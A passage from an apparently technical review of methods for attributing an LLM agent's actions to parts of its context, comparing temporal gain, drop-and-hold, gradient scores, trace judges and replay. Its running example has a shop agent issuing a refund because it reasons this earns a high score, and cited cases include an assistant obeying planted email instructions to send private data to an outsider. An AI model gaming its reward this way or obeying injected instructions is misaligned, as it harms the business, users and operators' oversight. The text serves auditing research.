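The difference *g*ᵢ is the temporal gain of component *C*ᵢ. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| History up to and including | Probability of the refund | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.02 | – |
| Memory | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Customer's message | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agent's thought that a refund earns a high score | 0.90 | 0.81 |

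Temporal gain scores the memory before the agent has written the thought, so it can find a cue that influenced the action through the agent's reasoning. Deleting the cue from the complete history may miss that influence.

One weakness of this measure is that the system prompt has no gain in the table, because nothing comes before it. The shop's definition of success is in the system prompt, so its effect is not measured. The logarithm also gives great weight to small probabilities. A component that raises the refund's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gets a slightly higher gain than one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.9. A component that first makes the action plausible, such as the customer's opening message, may therefore rank above the one that made it likely. Some of the shortened histories are also unusual inputs, since the model has to assign a probability to a refund call before any customer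 has spoken.

The toy models show how much temporal gain depends on the order of the cues. Suppose we start from a context with neither cue, then add the definition of success, followed by the memory. In the OR model, the definition raises the score from 0 to 1 and the memory adds nothing, so the earlier cue gets all the credit. In the AND model, the score stays at 0 until the memory raises it to 1, so the later cue gets all the credit. Swapping the cues would swap their temporal gains, although their roles in the model's decision would be the same.

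Unlike Shapley values, temporal gain uses only the order in which the run unfolded. Qian and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent's tool calls, memory updates and thoughts have a causal order that a set of retrieved documents lacks. The argument is good for cues that led the agent to take later steps, but less convincing for two cues that were both in the context when the agent chose the refund, because the model processed them together at that point.

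### Drop and hold

For the sentences in a high-scoring component, Qian and colleagues combine two measures. Let *H* be the history up to the end of that component and *s* a sentence in it:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log P(a \mid H) - \log P(a \mid H \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a \mid H)$$

Drop is the leave-one-out score and stands for necessity, while hold stands for sufficiency. The sentence's final score is their sum. The term for the full history *H* cancels, which leaves log *P*(*a* | *s*) − log *P*(*a* | *H* \ *s*). The method therefore compares how likely the action is given only the sentence with how likely it is given the rest of the history.

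Treating the toy models' cues as sentences, and their scores as the target, gives the following results.

| Sentence | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either cause in the OR model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either cause in the AND model | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A sentence with no influence | 0 | −1 | −1 |

An irrelevant sentence scores −1, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a sentence was irrelevant. In the OR model, the sum ranks sentences better than leave-one-out, which gives 0 to both the causes and the irrelevant sentence. But adding drop and hold hides the difference between OR and AND, which is clear when the two are reported separately, so an auditor would do better to keep both numbers.

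The history *H* also leaves out everything after the component. Suppose one sentence in the memory and a later policy would each have been enough to cause the refund. The sentence looks necessary when the history is cut off after the memory, even though deleting it from the full history changes nothing. The hold formula, as written, gives the model a single sentence with no system prompt or list of tools, so a sentence that shares words with the action may score well simply because the model can copy them.

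### Eight runs and five annotators

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the same model to compute the scores. The eight cases, which do not include the shop's refund, consist of seven they wrote themselves and one from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions.

One case is close to it, though. A financial assistant has instructions to be extremely frugal, but the user reports that an expensive laptop they bought against its advice has paid for itself. When the user later asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends it. The user's report had the highest temporal gain, and the top-ranked sentence in it was about earning $800 with the laptop. In another case, a user asks an assistant to read an email, and the assistant follows instructions planted in the email to send private data to an outsider. The method picked out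 the email and then the planted instructions.

In a third case, a fitness coach recommended gentle exercises to a user who had injured a knee. The highest-scoring component was the coach's earlier reply acknowledging the injury, not the user's message reporting it. Temporal gain therefore doesn't reliably identify where a reason entered the history. Finding the origin would require running the attribution again with the coach's earlier reply as the action.

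The GAIA case shows how easily people can over-read these scores. The agent wrongly answered "Belarus" after a search returned an article labelled "BELARUSIAN", which the method ranked first. Some of the agent's sentences saying it had not found the answer also scored quite highly. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was partly aware of its uncertainty, but that the search result outweighed it. However, high drop and hold values both indicate support for the answer, so the scores don't show that the agent's doubts counted against it.

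To compare methods, Qian and colleagues had five people independently mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these for 94% of components with drop and hold, and for 81% with either leave-one-out or ContextCite. Counting the top three sentences raised the figures to 100% and 94%. The gradient baseline ran out of memory on long cases, so its results exclude those cases.

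The exact proportions, 0.9375 and 0.8125, correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16. If there were 16 components, the whole advantage comes from two of them. If the methods differed only on those two, chance alone would favour the same method on both half the time.

More importantly, agreement with annotators measures how plausible an attribution seems to people, rather than whether it identifies what caused the action. This hardly matters for the planted email, because it is hard to see what else could have made the assistant write to that outsider. In the shop, however, five sensible people might all mark the written policy even though the agent was following the memory. Keeping only unanimous choices makes this problem worse, because it favours the most obvious reasons. Qian and colleagues could have tested faithfulness by removing the top sentences from the full history and letting the agent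 act again, but they did not.

### Asking about one part of an action

Chen and colleagues built a larger benchmark in which each action has one annotated primary component and, where applicable, a chain of components leading to the action. They provide two baselines, one that adds components step by step and one that removes them one at a time. Liu and colleagues object that a single answer is not enough when an action contains several decisions.

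Their own benchmark, A³Bench, therefore pairs each action with a question. Its 1,396 questions about simulated runs are of four kinds: which policy an action rested on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure affected a later action, and what led to an unsafe action. Each answer consists of a source, which is the step where the relevant basis first took effect, and the steps that carried it forward. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was also plausible, but leaving those out did not change which method came first overall.

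Most of the runs come from GPT-4.1, so Liu and colleagues compute the gradients on small open models, with the logit difference between the real action and the alternative as the target *J*. Each token *i* of the history then gets the score

$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \, \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(e_i, \hat{q})}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor adds up the absolute gradients over the token's embedding *e*ᵢ. The second is larger for tokens that are more similar to *q̂*, the average embedding of the question's content words. A step's score is the sum over its tokens divided by the square root of their number, so that long steps don't score higher just because of their length.

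The constant τ controls how much a token's similarity to the question affects its score. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for two of the three small models. At that setting, a token with a similarity of 0.5 outweighs one with a similarity of 0.1 by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, if their gradients are equal. This part of the score is a kind of word matching and does not depend on why any model acted.

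The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated source first, on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's runs. All the methods ran on the small models named at the top.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| Temporal gain | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Gradients with the question | 38% | 57% | 54% |

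The older methods were at a disadvantage because they were not given the question. Even without it, plain gradients adjusted for length beat ContextCite and leave-one-out on Granite and SmolLM in the average rank they gave the source (a measure that rewards placing it near the top). On Qwen, they did worse than both.

The result for temporal gain on Granite is strange. Choosing at random among about 40 units would find the source at least 2% of the time, so something systematic must have put a wrong unit first. Yet the source was among the top three for 42% of the questions. A component such as the customer's opening message may nearly always have got the largest gain, for the reason given above.

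Liu and colleagues then combined the three small models. If all three rank the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise, a slightly larger model picks from their top candidates. The combined system found the source for 64.5% of the questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they asked to read the whole record. Claude was slightly better at recovering the steps in between. The results varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of question.

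| Question | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy an action rested on | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure spread | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Repeated cues explain most of the poor result on values. In 73% of those errors, the system chose a later mention of the right information. In one run, an agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history at step 12, used it to update an order at step 17 and then used it again in the action under study. The system chose step 17, which counts as wrong because the answer key records where the code entered the history, not which copy the model read. GPT-4.1 may have copied the code from step 17.

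### Can a method be faithful to a model it never runs?

Two agents with identical histories could both cancel a booking, one because of the airline's policy and the other because of a remembered success. The system of Liu and colleagues would receive the same text in both cases and return the same answer. If that answer is read as the cause of the action, it must be wrong for at least one of the agents. For the same reason, the system would fail a randomization test on the acting model, since replacing GPT-4.1's weights with random numbers would leave every score for the recorded action unchanged.

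A high score on A³Bench therefore can't show that the method is faithful to GPT-4.1. One of Liu and colleagues' own experiments supports this. For runs by Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are open, they could compute the gradients on the model that had acted. Two Granite models found the annotated sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, although they were much less likely to choose the same actions. This would be surprising if the answer key described what happened inside Qwen, but it makes sense if the key describes the text, which another model may read just as well.

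Liu and colleagues say that their traces don't establish causal mechanisms within the acting model. For many audits, such a trace is enough. If an order went to the wrong address, the operator needs to know where that address entered the record, and can confirm it by checking the record. The repair is the same whichever of three identical copies of the address the model attended to.

The defence is weaker for questions about policy. A record can show that a rule permits the refund, and a method can reliably find that rule, even if the agent would have issued the refund without it. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent enforces the policy has to change the policy and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

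### Evidence that the agent should not have used

An action can be correct and still depend on the wrong cue. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its context contains her address from a trusted directory, an outdated address from memory, and a note from an untrusted source that names someone else. Whether a cue may influence the agent depends on the decision. The outdated address is harmless when the agent chooses the email tool, but it conflicts with the directory address when the agent fills in the recipient.

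The researchers built 450 tasks of this kind, each with eight removable cues. In their main test, they added a statement to the context and changed the label describing its source as trusted or untrusted, while keeping the statement, its position and the policy on which sources count the same. Across five open models, changing the label changed the decision in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right answer and in 1.7% when it supported that answer.

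Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the decisions and made 1.2% wrong. But untrusted statements still influenced the models. A trusted competing statement lowered the right answer's log-odds by 2.08 on average, and an untrusted one lowered them by 1.10. This test gives better evidence about cause than a ranking of the cues, because only the label differs between the two runs. However, it tests only written labels, and real agents receive untrusted text through emails and web pages, which may not carry such labels.

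The researchers also removed valid evidence to see what the model would rely on instead. In one task, the user authorizes two bags, but the memory contains an outdated preference for four. Qwen3-4B books two. It books four when the user's authorization is removed, and two again when the memory is removed as well. The memory probably didn't affect the original booking, so a leave-one-out score near zero for it would be correct. But that score would be a poor guide to the next booking, where the authorization might be missing. In 2.4% of comparisons, a correct answer became wrong when valid evidence was removed, then correct again when the competing cues were also removed. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so this figure doesn't estimate how often deployed agents fail in this way.

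With eight cues there are only 256 combinations, so the researchers could run them all and calculate an interaction score for every set of cues *B*:

$$I(B) = \sum_{Z \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B| - |Z|} \, v(Z)$$

Here *v*(*Z*) is the target score when only the cues in *Z* are present, and |*B*| is the number of cues in *B*. For two cues, this is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. In the toy models, the results are the coefficients in the formulas *m* + *d* − *md* and *md*.

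| Set of cues | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 1 | 0 |
| Definition alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | −1 | 1 |

A negative interaction means that the cues can replace each other, and a positive one means that they depend on each other. The scores distinguish the two models, but even when limited to sets of at most three cues, they take 697 runs to compute for 16 cues and would take 10,701 for a history of 40 components.

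The interactions also measure something different from the effect of deletion. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* averages them over contexts with much of the evidence missing. The share that involved unauthorized competitors was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with the effect of deleting those cues from the full context. An operator who wants to know what clearing the memory would do now can clear it in a test run. The interactions are more useful for finding cues that could determine the action later.

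### Diagnosing a run from its trace

Some researchers think attribution scores are the wrong tool for agents. Chaduvula and colleagues compared these scores with trace-based diagnosis, in which a language model reads the log of a run and reports which rules of good conduct the agent broke. Their judge, GPT-5, checked six rules, such as tracking the state of the task and choosing suitable tools. It had no information about whether the run had succeeded.

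On 50 airline tasks, the judge found state-tracking errors in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. The success rate was 37.5% with such an error and 73.5% without one. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. However, the paper's summary of the same benchmark counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six rules to compare, the difference is suggestive at best. A second benchmark had only two successful runs, so its comparisons mean very little.

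Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in agents, but they did not apply it to an agent's context. They turned each run into six yes-or-no labels from a judge, trained a logistic regression to predict success from the labels, and used SHAP to explain that regression. The resulting scores show which labels the regression relied on. They can't show whether a memory or a tool result led to a particular call, because neither was an input to the regression. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the scores explain the regression and not the cause of any one failure.

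The trace-based methods in the comparison also don't identify the cause of an action. In the shop example, a judge could report that the agent chose an unsuitable tool when it issued the refund. This warning would be useful and requires no access to the model, but it wouldn't explain why the agent chose the tool.

Judges have also done poorly at finding the step that made a run fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, is only about 14%. Liu and colleagues collected similar results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the benchmark's automatically generated runs, GPT-4o found the exact step 14% to 17% of the time across three ways of prompting it, while random guessing found it 19% of the time. Newer models may well do better, as Claude's results on A³Bench suggest, though the questions there are different.

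### Running the agent again

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that receives a message with a planted demand for a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The call is the most visible step, but it follows mechanically from the decision before it. The remedy is to change a step, run the agent again from that point and see whether the outcome changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event *e* as

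$$\Delta U(e) = U(\text{original run}) - U(\text{run with } e \text{ removed})$$

where *U* measures how well the run achieved its goal. For a question about the refund itself, we could set *U* to 1 if the agent issues a refund and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike leave-one-out on a fixed history, this lets the agent write new thoughts and make new calls, so it measures a cue's total effect.

The survey adds that *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to detect redundancy and synergy between events. The values alone can't distinguish the two, since they give each cue ½ in both the OR and the AND model. But the replays used to compute them include runs with only one of the two events, and those runs reveal the difference.

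An agent may act differently when a run is replayed, even if nothing has changed. *DriftGuard* (2026), which looks for memories that change an agent's behaviour, therefore starts both versions of a run from the same saved state with the same random seed. In one version, a language model has rewritten the suspect memory to neutralize it. Another prompt extracts the first decision the agent makes afterwards, so that differences in wording don't count. The researchers keep a pair only if the rewriting removed the suspected influence and left the ordinary content of the task unchanged.

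The test uses three pairs of replays per memory and takes a majority vote, which detects strong effects more reliably than weak ones. If a memory changes the decision in 30% of pairs, the vote will detect the effect only about 22% of the time. An operator who cares about occasional mistaken refunds would need many more replays.

Replays can also test attribution methods that need less computation. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in its context. The training uses a model that predicts how keeping all of one tool's output would affect later costs. The researchers checked these predictions by replaying the agent from saved states, changing one tool's setting at a time. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and 84% of the predictions had the right sign. These replays measured effects on cost, not on the choice of action,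 but the same design would work for attribution scores for refunds. It would test faithfulness directly, because it would compare the scores with what the agent does rather than with what annotators expect.

An agent's stated motives need a similar test. Suppose the shop's agent writes "a refund is the surest way to a high score" before it issues the refund. We can delete that sentence, let the agent continue from the same point many times and count the refunds. If the count hardly falls, the sentence may have been unnecessary, or the agent may have written the same thought again in other words. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, and it uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to deletion.

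Suppose the thought returns in 80 of 100 such continuations, and the agent gives a refund in 76 of those 80 and in 6 of the other 20. The motive looks unimportant if we consider only the overall refund rate of 82%, but it looks decisive once we see that the rate is 95% with the thought and 30% without it. That gap may be misleading too, because the continuations without the thought could differ in other ways, such as the agent happening to check the policy in most of them. To separate these explanations, we could keep the earlier text fixed, resample whenever the thought reappears until the agent continues without it, and then count the refunds.
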